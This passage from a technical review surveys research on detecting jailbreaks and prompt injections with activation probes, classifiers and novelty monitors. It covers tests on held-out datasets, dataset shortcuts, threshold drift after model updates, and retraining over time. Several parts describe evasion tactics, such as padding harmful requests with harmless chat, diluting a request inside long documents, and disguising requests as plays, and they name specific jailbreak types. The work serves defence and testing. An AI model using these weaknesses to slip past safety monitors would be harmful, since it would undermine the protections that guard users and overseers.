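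If *k* is 1, a probe needs nine times as many examples as its half-gain size to reach 90% of the improvement, or about 200 for the first two concepts and 1,500 for "instruction". The individual estimates are rough. For a third of the curves that showed any real improvement, the 95% interval for *m* covered more than a factor of ten.

The concept and the evaluation set together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The choice of generator, probe model and prompt explained less than 10%, and most of the rest was noise or interactions between these factors. A developer therefore cannot generally expect a better generator to greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For "instruction", however, the generator mattered about as much as the evaluation set.

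### Why some concepts need more

The "instruction" evaluation has six kinds of conversation and the others have four, but the two extra kinds explain little of the difference. To find the cause, Checkervarty trained separate probes on examples of a single kind, on the full mix, and on the mix without the kind under test. The medians below come from examples written with the detailed prompt, except those in the last column, which come from real conversations.

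| Concept | Half-gain size with the right kind only | Times more examples needed from the full mix | Improvement kept without the right kind | Transfer between kinds (AUROC) | Transfer, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 11 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For every concept, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples of a single kind to reach half the improvement. The concepts differed mainly in whether examples of one kind also taught the probe to recognize the others, which the transfer score measures by training on one kind and testing on the rest. A probe trained on high-stakes medical records could recognize high-stakes chatbot conversations almost as well, but training on unjustified refusals helped much less with recognizing replies that contradict a document. Checkervarty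 attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between "instruction" and the other two concepts to this difference in coverage, or 66% with real conversations.

A developer can use the transfer score to plan how much data to generate. If a concept has *K* kinds and a transfer score of *T*, Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples a full mix needs as

1 + 2 × (*K* − 1) × (1 − *T*).

Suppose a developer lists five disguises for requests to the homework assistant, such as plays, codes and translations, and measures a transfer score of 0.7 between them. The formula gives 3.4, so if each disguise alone needed 10 examples to reach half its improvement, a mix of all five would need about 34. The formula's estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 sets of real conversations, but for only 8 of the 13 sets of generated conversations.

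It did worse on generated data partly because generated kinds resemble each other more than real ones do (see the last two columns of the table). For "instruction", the transfer score from generated examples gave an estimate of 3.0, about half the measured value. This is a problem for rapid response, because the developer may have only generated examples.

Checkervarty also tried generating the data in other ways. A short prompt about a single evaluation set cut the median half-gain size for "instruction" from about 100 to 38. In another experiment, a language model spent ten rounds looking for conversations that the probe misclassified, and the probe was then trained on them. With detailed descriptions of the traffic, this raised the AUROC by 0.12 for "instruction", 0.05 for "high-stakes" and less than 0.01 for "harmful". None of these probes beat the best one trained on ordinary generated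 examples.

Combining examples from several generators improved the "high-stakes" probes, made no difference to the "harmful" probes and generally made the "instruction" probes worse. The best generator for one concept was often not the best for another, so the developer would have to test the generators for each new behaviour, which requires labelled examples of that behaviour.

### From test scores to a working detector

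Checkervarty trained the probes only on generated examples but used real ones to decide when to stop training. Training goes through the same data many times, and a probe that trains for too long fits quirks of that data. The stopping point depended on performance on separate labelled conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets (1,908 for "high-stakes", 290 for "harmful" and 404 for "instruction"). A developer who has only a description would have to use generated conversations for this step too and might stop at a worse point. The results with 30 or 80 examples are therefore closer to a best case than to a prediction of what that developer would get.

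None of the three concepts is a jailbreak technique, either. A technique that always uses the same template might need few examples, while one with many unrelated disguises might behave more like "instruction". Checkervarty, Kirch, Dower and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) that the effect of the data-generation method varies greatly between behaviours. (Off-policy data is text that the monitored model did not produce.) The method mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. Many jailbreaks probably belong in that group, since a request for a play about a teacher can disguise a harmful request or be ordinary drama homework.

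AUROC is also a poor measure of how a detector performs at a usable threshold. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six datasets unlike the training data, where the mean AUROC was above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be good enough alone where false alarms directly affect users.

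The probe's main advantage was that it used about a millionth of the computation of the larger language models, assuming that the protected model's activations were already available. It could therefore screen all traffic and send uncertain cases to a slower detector. This kind of combination often matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the computation.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Humour, ethical-sounding language and harmless surrounding text could lower its score on dangerous requests. Attackers deliberately use these to disguise their requests, so recall on real jailbreaks could be lower than in these tests.

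Adding 32 real, labelled conversations from the intended setting substantially improved the probes, and with more of them the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. The generated examples remained useful even with 256 real ones. A developer could therefore release a probe trained on generated examples and improve it as real attacks come in, as long as someone finds and labels them.

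McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the training data and to label the evaluation data. The probes may therefore have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes rather than a more general concept, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Checkervarty reused four of the six datasets with the same labels, so the good "high-stakes" results in the two studies are not independent.

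### Rules built from reusable elements

A detector normally needs new training data for each new definition. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by training one detector to recognize small, reusable elements of behaviour and combining them into rules. The 23 elements include making a threat, building trust, pretending to be human and discussing taxes. The rule for scams by a fake tax authority flags any conversation that contains both a threat and a discussion of taxes.

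For the homework assistant, a developer might train elements for "gives a finished answer", "discusses schoolwork" and "speaks as a character". A rule that requires all three would cover the teacher in the play. If pupils switched to asking for answers in song lyrics, the developer could extend the rule without retraining if there was already an element for writing songs. Otherwise, the developer would need examples of the new element and would have to retrain the detector.

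Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the detector on 300 short texts for each element, written by GPT-4.1. They asked the protected model to revise each text while thinking about the element and recorded its activations as it wrote, which produced a clearer signal than simply feeding it the texts. They then trained a small neural network to recognize the elements from these activations. The network added less than 1% to the protected model's running time.

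The GAVEL paper tested nine rules on generated conversations, including benign ones on closely related subjects. With Mistral-7B as the protected model, GAVEL's balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of benign conversations it let through) averaged 96%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained directly on examples of the nine types of misuse. GAVEL's false positive rate averaged under 1%, compared with 7% for the classifier.

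GAVEL flagged only 0.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection but 8.8% from another. At the higher rate, a service with a million benign requests a day would get 88,000 false alarms. One possible cause is that GAVEL counts an element of a rule as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for a villain's threat in a story and later asks about a tax return could trigger the tax-scam rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that checking shorter stretches of conversation might help.

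They also built a tool that turns a written description into new elements, rules and training data without human help. On samples from three public datasets, the resulting detectors had a recall of 76% for phishing, 97% for political risk, and 91% and 98% for two types of hate speech. Of the study's tests, this one is the closest to a rapid response from a description alone, but it did not measure false alarms.

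Reading activations helped against disguised misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which applied the same definitions to the text of each conversation. The two performed similarly on undisguised conversations. When the researchers padded the misuse with harmless chat, GPT-4 caught between 0% and 55% of it, depending on the category, while GAVEL still caught at least 86%. GAVEL's advantage was less consistent when a language model rewrote the conversations to be subtler. For tax scams rewritten this way, GAVEL caught 71% and GPT-4 caught 91%. None of these attacks targeted GAVEL, and the researchers leave open whether someone could obtain the harmful result without triggering the elements in its rules.

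## Tests on attacks, traffic and models absent from training

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on attacks closely related to their training data. Even the altered strategies in RapidResponseBench were variants of attacks the developer had already seen. A deployed detector also has to handle unrelated attacks, unfamiliar harmless requests and new versions of the model it protects. Researchers can simulate each of these changes by keeping the relevant data out of training.

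### Why random splits overstate performance

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this several times, so each example is tested once. Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble the ones already collected.

Suppose the developer of the homework assistant has 500 jailbreaks from a pupils' forum and 500 harmless questions from a school's help desk. Unlike the help-desk questions, the forum posts usually begin with "hey tutor". A random split puts forum posts in both the training and the test data, so a detector that flags "hey tutor" will score well. It will then miss jailbreaks from other sources that lack the phrase, and block harmless questions from pupils who use it. A dataset shortcut is a feature like this one, which predicts the label only because it indicates where an example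 came from.

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer gathers data from several sources, trains a detector on all but one, and tests it on the one left out, so the detector can't rely on having learned quirks specific to that source. Repeating this for each source shows how well the detector performs on data from unfamiliar sources.

A developer can also leave out a whole attack family by removing every example of one technique from the training data. This shows whether the detector recognizes an unfamiliar technique, but the detector can still use the shortcut if other attacks from the same forum stay in the training data. Leaving out the forum removes the shortcut, but other sources may contain the same techniques, so a thorough test does both.

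### Scores on datasets left out of training

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary questions and emails. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and tested the probes both ways.

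| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe ranked a benign prompt above an attack in 4 of every 1,000 pairs under cross-validation and in 88 of every 1,000 when its training data excluded the dataset being tested. Part of this increase may arise because the AUROC compares scores from different probes, one for each left-out dataset, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale.

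Accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by very different amounts. The Llama probe classified 99.5% of prompts in a collection of password-extraction attempts correctly when its training data included other prompts from that collection, and 79.4% when it did not. On one dataset that mixes injections with harmless prompts, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another it dropped only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two kinds of test used different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

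A detector with a good average across datasets can still do badly on one of them. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist largely of harmful requests without elaborate disguises. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. The same kind of probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them, although its cross-validation score was nearly perfect.

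Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. Removing both collections of harmful requests cut accuracy on them to 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when only one was removed, so training on each had helped the probe recognize the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than removing a single dataset. Within each of these two categories, the datasets apparently differ so much that training on one hardly helps the probe recognize another.

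Retraining a simple probe for each left-out dataset takes minutes, so developers can run this test even when time is short. The test could be too expensive for a large guard model that needs fine-tuning each time. The result also depends on the choice of datasets, because the test will still be too easy if their creators all used similar methods.

### Dataset shortcuts

To test whether the probes could be relying on shortcuts, Fomin trained a separate classifier on the same activations as the main probe to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so recognizing one of these datasets is enough to get the label right.

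Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier gives each feature a weight. If the weight depends on one dataset, it will shrink or change sign when that dataset is missing from training. For feature *j*,

retention = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ(without dataset *i*) / *w*ⱼ(with all datasets), taken over every dataset *i*.

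Suppose a feature for email headings has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.5 after the developer removes one set of emails. Its retention is at most 0.25. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 among the top 50 for Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable cut-offs gave between 7 and 28 shortcuts for Llama.

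Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so they looked like good signs of an attack. They worked only because of the particular mix of datasets. A developer who checked which features were common in attacks would not have recognized them as shortcuts.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test. Removing all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. The gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts, so datasets with a single label do not fully explain it.

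Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the datasets gave the worst result. It raised recall on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks. Leave-one-out testing can reveal this weakness, but Fomin found no way to fix it.

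### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* when they left attack types, rather than datasets, out of the training data. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. Its recall averaged 98.3% with random splits. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that type.

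| Type left out of training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to act as a more powerful model | 100% |
| Claims to switch on an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
| Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Asks the model to play a character | 96% |
| Argues that breaking the rules is ethical | 92% |

These tests are easier than they look, because the first three types in the table belong to one broader group and the training data still included types closely related to each. It included no types closely related to the ethical arguments, and the detector missed 8% of them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the detector is more likely to miss jailbreaks whose strategies differ more from the known ones.

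The types were not fully separate either. Hawkins and colleagues labelled some of the jailbreaks by hand and the rest with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of each type probably stayed in the training data under another label. About 95% of the jailbreaks also came from a single collection. The detector could have relied on wording that their writers shared, such as frequent mentions of OpenAI and its ethical rules. A detector is therefore likely to do worse than 92% on a new family of jailbreaks.

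### Noticing that an attack is new

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that watches a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known attack method explains them. Such an alarm would help if a detector is likely to miss unfamiliar attacks. The monitor uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new example is by ranking it among stored ones.

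For each known method, the monitor summarizes the protected model's activations on a set of attacks as a centre and a typical spread. It then measures how far a separate set of stored attacks lies from that centre. When a new prompt arrives, it calculates

*p* = (1 + number of stored attacks at least as far from the centre) / (number of stored attacks + 1).

If 4 of the 99 stored attacks are at least as far away as the new prompt, *p* is 0.05. A low value means the prompt would be unusual for that method.

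A single unusual prompt is weak evidence, so the monitor averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts for each known method. More unusual prompts have a larger −log *p*. The average should be around 1 for a method the attacker is using, and it would be 3 if every prompt had a *p* of 0.05. The monitor raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages stays above roughly 2.4 for three prompts in a row.

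Taking the lowest average prevents false alarms about known attacks. Suppose the developer of the homework assistant knows about requests disguised as plays and requests written in code. A new series of plays doesn't resemble the coded requests, but it matches the earlier plays, so the lowest average stays low. If pupils start asking for answers in song lyrics, their requests resemble neither known method, so both averages rise.

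Qian and colleagues tested the monitor with eleven attack methods on four language models, leaving out one method each time. When a stream switched to the unseen method halfway through, the monitor raised an alarm 45.8% of the time. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream did so 64.8% of the time. Neither version raised a false alarm in the 1,835 streams that used one known method throughout.

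The monitor detected new methods more often the farther they were from the nearest known method, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. Qian and colleagues calculated this distance from the same *p* values that trigger the alarm, which makes the correlation less impressive. It confirms their mathematical analysis, but a developer can't use it to predict whether the monitor will detect an attack that nobody has seen yet.

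This need not conflict with the finding of Hawkins and colleagues that more distinctive jailbreaks are harder to detect, because an ordinary detector flags prompts for their similarity to known attacks and the monitor flags them for dissimilarity. Each could therefore catch attacks that the other misses. In a replay of stored attacks on Llama-2-7B, adding the monitor to Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 30.4% to 37.4%, or to 40.0% with the version that accumulates evidence. The monitor sent another 12% to 16% of the prompts in these streams to stricter review, and the calculation of blocked attacks assumes that this review stops every attack it receives.

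The streams contained only attacks. On a live service, the developer would first have to separate suspicious prompts from ordinary requests, and an attack that existing detectors miss entirely might never enter the stream.

### Probes that transfer better

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved probes on unfamiliar datasets with little extra compute by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asks the model to begin its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign", and the probe reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original message as usual.

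They tested this with three models and nine datasets containing attacks, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. In a second version, they asked the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" without explaining what the letters meant. The recall figures below are averages over the nine datasets.

| Model | AUROC gain, "A" or "B" | AUROC gain, "malicious" or "benign" | Recall at 1% false positives, no instruction | Recall, "A" or "B" | Recall, "malicious" or "benign" |
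|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.038 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.027 | 0.032 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.012 | 0.006 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

The meaningless letters improved the ranking about as much as the real categories did. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean had no effect on Llama, and on Gemma it had a smaller effect than the letters did. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the categories are. But at a strict threshold, naming the real categories helped Llama and Gemma further. Recall at one low false positive rate is a noisy measure, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

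Gemma's activations suggest one reason for the improvement. Without an added instruction, the direction that separates attacks from benign prompts differs for nearly every dataset, so a probe trained on some datasets transfers poorly to others. With the instruction, these directions almost coincide. This does not explain Llama's slightly larger improvement, because Llama's directions were already fairly similar without it.

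The improved probes generalize better, but they still miss about half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The results also vary by dataset, and on password-extraction attempts the instruction cut Qwen's recall from 15% to almost nothing. In a preliminary test, wording tailored to one benchmark worked less well on other kinds of input. Rewriting the instruction to describe the latest jailbreak might therefore make the probe worse at detecting new ones.

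### Unfamiliar harmless requests

A detector can wrongly flag more harmless traffic when that kind of traffic was absent from its training. One of Fomin's datasets contains ordinary emails from Enron, a former US energy company. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. An assistant that starts reading its users' email could therefore block many more harmless messages, even if its detector has not changed.

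Specialist subjects cause similar problems. In PIDS-Bench, the benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim tested detectors on subjects that differed from their training data. A simple word-counting classifier flagged 25.2% of harmless legal prompts, although it caught as many attacks as before. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about computer code but nearly all attacks on the other subjects. A single score for all subjects would not have distinguished these two failures, which need different remedies.

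The benchmark also includes harmless prompts on topics close to security, taken from public collections. One detector with an F1 score above 98% on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three types of detector and found none that kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The lowest false positive rates they could reach were between 23% and 28%. They picked the prompts to provoke false alarms, so ordinary users would see fewer.

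A prompt's formatting affected false alarms more than its source did. In every collection, harmless prompts structured like an injection set off more false alarms than other harmless prompts. For the homework assistant, such a prompt might be a worksheet that a teacher pastes in with the line "Ignore question 3 and answer the rest".

The standard remedy for false alarms is to also train on harmless examples that look like attacks. When Shire and Kim did this with examples assembled for the purpose, false alarms nearly disappeared on similar test prompts, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Adding more examples of the same kind did not help. A developer who asks a language model to write the harmless examples for both training and testing may therefore wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples closer to the public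 ones would work.

### Long and multi-turn conversations

A detector trained on short messages may also fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did much worse on long ones.

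The way a probe combines its token scores explains part of the failure. Suppose a probe averages them, and ten harmful words score 10 each while the rest score 0. The average is 1 in a 100-word message but 0.01 in a 10,000-word document, so anyone can hide the request by pasting it into a long text. Softmax pooling dilutes the request less, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes with learned weights of this kind raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

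They tried two other designs. MultiMax gives the probe several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each set, and adds these scores up. The other slides a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. In the example above, the highest window scores 10 however long the document is. But a longer document has more windows in which harmless text could score high by chance, so a developer still has to measure false alarms on long benign texts.

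These designs improved results on long inputs without needing long training examples. Training on long inputs would have taken more than ten times the computing resources for similar results, mostly because of the memory needed to handle so many activations. In a rapid response, this saving may determine whether the developer can retrain the probe on the same day.

Multi-turn conversations also needed suitable training data. Kramár and colleagues included attacks spread over several turns and harmless conversations that resembled them. They concluded that good generalization takes both a suitable design and varied training data, but they do not consider the problems of multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks fully solved.

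Like McKenzie and colleagues, they also sent cases the probe was uncertain about to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash checked about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. Such a combination can cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash. As in OpenAI's two-stage system, a harmful prompt never reaches the language model if the first stage confidently classifies it as harmless. Google DeepMind has used these findings in probes that protect public versions of Gemini.

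### Updates to the protected model

An update to the protected model can change a probe's false positive rate even if the attacks and the traffic stay the same. In the simplest case, the update raises all the probe's scores by the same amount.

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update raises all scores by 0.7 and the threshold stays the same, the probe flags every benign prompt that used to score above 1.63, which is 5.2% of them. On a million benign requests a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 52,000. The AUROC does not change, because attack scores also rise by 0.7 and the ranking of prompts stays the same.

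An update can also lower the scores. If attack scores have a mean of 3 and the same spread, the probe catches 75% of attacks before the update and 49% after scores drop by 0.7. False alarms fall to 0.1%, so users have fewer false alarms to complain about, and the developer may mistake the change for an improvement.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 updates of public language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model and kept it for the new one. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases they examined first. In a second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The groups differed in the kind of update and the format of the input, so the study can't show which difference made the second group more stable.

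In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so a developer who checked only that metric would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread, so the worked example is a little too simple. If benign scores have a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* after the update and still follow a bell curve, the false positive rate at threshold *T* is

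1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With no change in the mean, an increase in the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3 would raise the rate from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim found that a model based on only these two quantities predicted the change in the false positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Among the 22 cases in which the rate had clearly moved, it did so in 77.3%.

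The developer can find this problem without labelling new data by keeping the benign prompts used to set the original threshold and rescoring them with the updated model. Shire and Kim used an estimate based on such prompts and caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on AUROC. Their estimate also raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases.

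Setting a new threshold on the same prompts returned the false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine cases. However, the stored prompts must resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite a similar study in which the method worked only with benign prompts from the population used to validate the original threshold. Resetting the threshold does not measure recall, so the developer also needs to run known attacks through the updated model.

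### Thresholds set on too few examples

A threshold can fail without any update if the developer chose it on too little data. Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent that has just read a prompt injection will carry out the attacker's instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. For two other probes, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao treats the result as provisional because the study had planned for at least 40 cases.

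The false-alarm rate also depends on how false alarms are counted. Gao let the agent attempt each task ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered one. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who measures false alarms per message will therefore underestimate how often the detector interrupts a long conversation.

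There is also a minimum amount of data for setting a threshold. Suppose a developer places it just above the highest score among *n* independent benign sessions. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is no more than *α*, the developer needs

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *α*).

This gives 59 sessions for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent sessions, too few even for a rate of 10%. Synthetic variants of the same few sessions do not count towards these numbers because they are not independent. The numbers are minimums, since a threshold above every benign score may catch very few attacks.

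### Tests to run before release

All of these experiments use fixed collections of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed test sets suggest. The last test in the table covers adaptive attacks, and the others cover the failures described above.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Leave out each dataset in turn | A probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets |
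| Leave out each attack family, along with its close relatives | A detector missed more of the jailbreaks that had no relatives in its training data |
| Look at the worst dataset as well as the average | A probe caught 91% of one set of harmful requests and 43% of another |
| Measure false positives on each kind of traffic the product will receive | False alarms on emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% |
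| Take difficult harmless prompts from a source not used in training | Extra training examples removed false alarms only on prompts of the same kind |
| Try the longest inputs and conversations the product allows | Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones |
| Measure recall at the chosen threshold | A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 attacks |
| Count false alarms per session, on enough independent sessions | Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave up to 20% |
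| Score stored benign prompts and known attacks again after every model update | False positives rose from 1% to 15% with almost no change in AUROC |
| Let skilled testers attack the finished detector and revise their attempts | Fixed test sets underestimate attackers who adapt |

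## Detectors followed over time on real users and attackers

Leave-one-out tests imitate a change in attacks or traffic by hiding part of the data. Researchers can also keep the data in date order and check how well a detector built in one month works in later months. This tests the detector on real changes in people's attacks and requests, at roughly the pace they occurred.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in date order

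*JailbreaksOverTime* covers February to December 2023, with 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The benign prompts are real chatbot requests from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks are also real texts, but the researchers had to estimate how often people used each one because AI companies keep their traffic private.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to imitate a novice, who tends to pick a jailbreak with many votes, or an experienced user, who tends to pick one gaining votes quickly. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

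The other 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Its labels were too unreliable to train a detector on. The researchers used keywords to remove 1,036 of its 2,674 distinct prompts, mainly role-play stories that work for only one purpose, and checked the remaining 1,638 by hand. To find jailbreaks hidden in WildChat, they ran its prompts through Mistral-7B, read the 1,200 whose answers a moderation tool flagged as harmful, and found 54 jailbreaks. A jailbreak that failed against Mistral would have stayed in the data as a benign prompt.

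The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious software, suggests that misses tend to grow more than false alarms because malicious programs change more over time than ordinary ones.

The 5.5% figure probably depends on a small number of jailbreaks. The JailbreakChat data contains only 76 distinct ones, each appearing about 40 times on average with different requests. One new jailbreak that became popular could noticeably raise the miss rate. The attackers were also not trying to evade this detector, which did not exist in 2023.

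### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The first remedy in the study keeps the detector up to date without new human labels. The researchers first train the detector on a month of prompts labeled by people, starting from the beginning of the data. At the end of each following week, the current detector labels all of that week's prompts as attacks or benign. The researchers treat these labels as correct and retrain the detector on all the prompts collected so far. The new version then classifies the following week's prompts.

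This can work if attacks change in small steps. Suppose the homework assistant's detector recognizes requests for a play in which a teacher reads out the answers. When pupils switch to film scripts, the requests are similar enough for the detector to flag them. After training on the film scripts, it may also recognize a radio drama that the original version would have missed. But if pupils go straight from plays to song lyrics, the detector might label those requests benign, and retraining would then teach it that they are harmless.

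With a month of human labels at the start, the method worked as well as having people label every prompt. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate, including for variations that made self-labelling less reliable.

| Setup | No retraining | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
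| One week of initial labels, monthly updates | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, small classifier on an unchanged Llama model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, caught 86.9% at the same false positive rate. Retraining helped more at the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, where weekly self-labelling raised recall from 95.8% to 99.7%.

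In three rows, the detector did worse after retraining on its own labels than without retraining. These differences are small, and the researchers ran each variation only once. Even in the main comparison, which they repeated ten times, the result without retraining was uncertain by two percentage points. The gap between retraining on the detector's own labels and on human labels is more convincing, because it exceeds two points in every row except the first.

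To save computation, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, but recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Those prompts are the most informative if a person labels them, but they are also the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel.

### How labelling errors accumulate

The next version of the detector learns from any wrong label and may then mislabel similar prompts with more confidence. *LFreeDA* (2025), another paper on malicious software, calls this self-poisoning and warns that errors spread rapidly when the data changes sharply.

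*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) derives a limit on the damage when each change is small. If the initial error is *α*₀, the error after *T* rounds of self-labelling is at most

*α*₀ × exp(*cT*),

where *c* is a constant. If *c* is 0.69, the limit doubles each round, so an initial error of 0.2% could reach 51% after eight rounds. The paper includes an example in which the error really does grow by a constant factor each time, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Adapting in small steps is still safer than adapting to a large change all at once, which can leave the detector wrong about every case.

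*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves a much tighter limit on error, which grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round added 0.2 percentage points, the same detector would have an error of at most 1.8% after eight rounds. The two results rest on different assumptions, and a developer cannot easily tell which ones fit a given stream of jailbreaks. For example, the 2020 limit requires attacks to remain a constant share of traffic, but that share would change when a jailbreak spreads on social media.

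A developer can check for accumulating errors or deliberate tampering by having people label a small sample of prompts each week. *MORPH* (Alam et al., 2024) proposes combining a malware detector's own labels with some human labels.

### Finding jailbreaks by their effect

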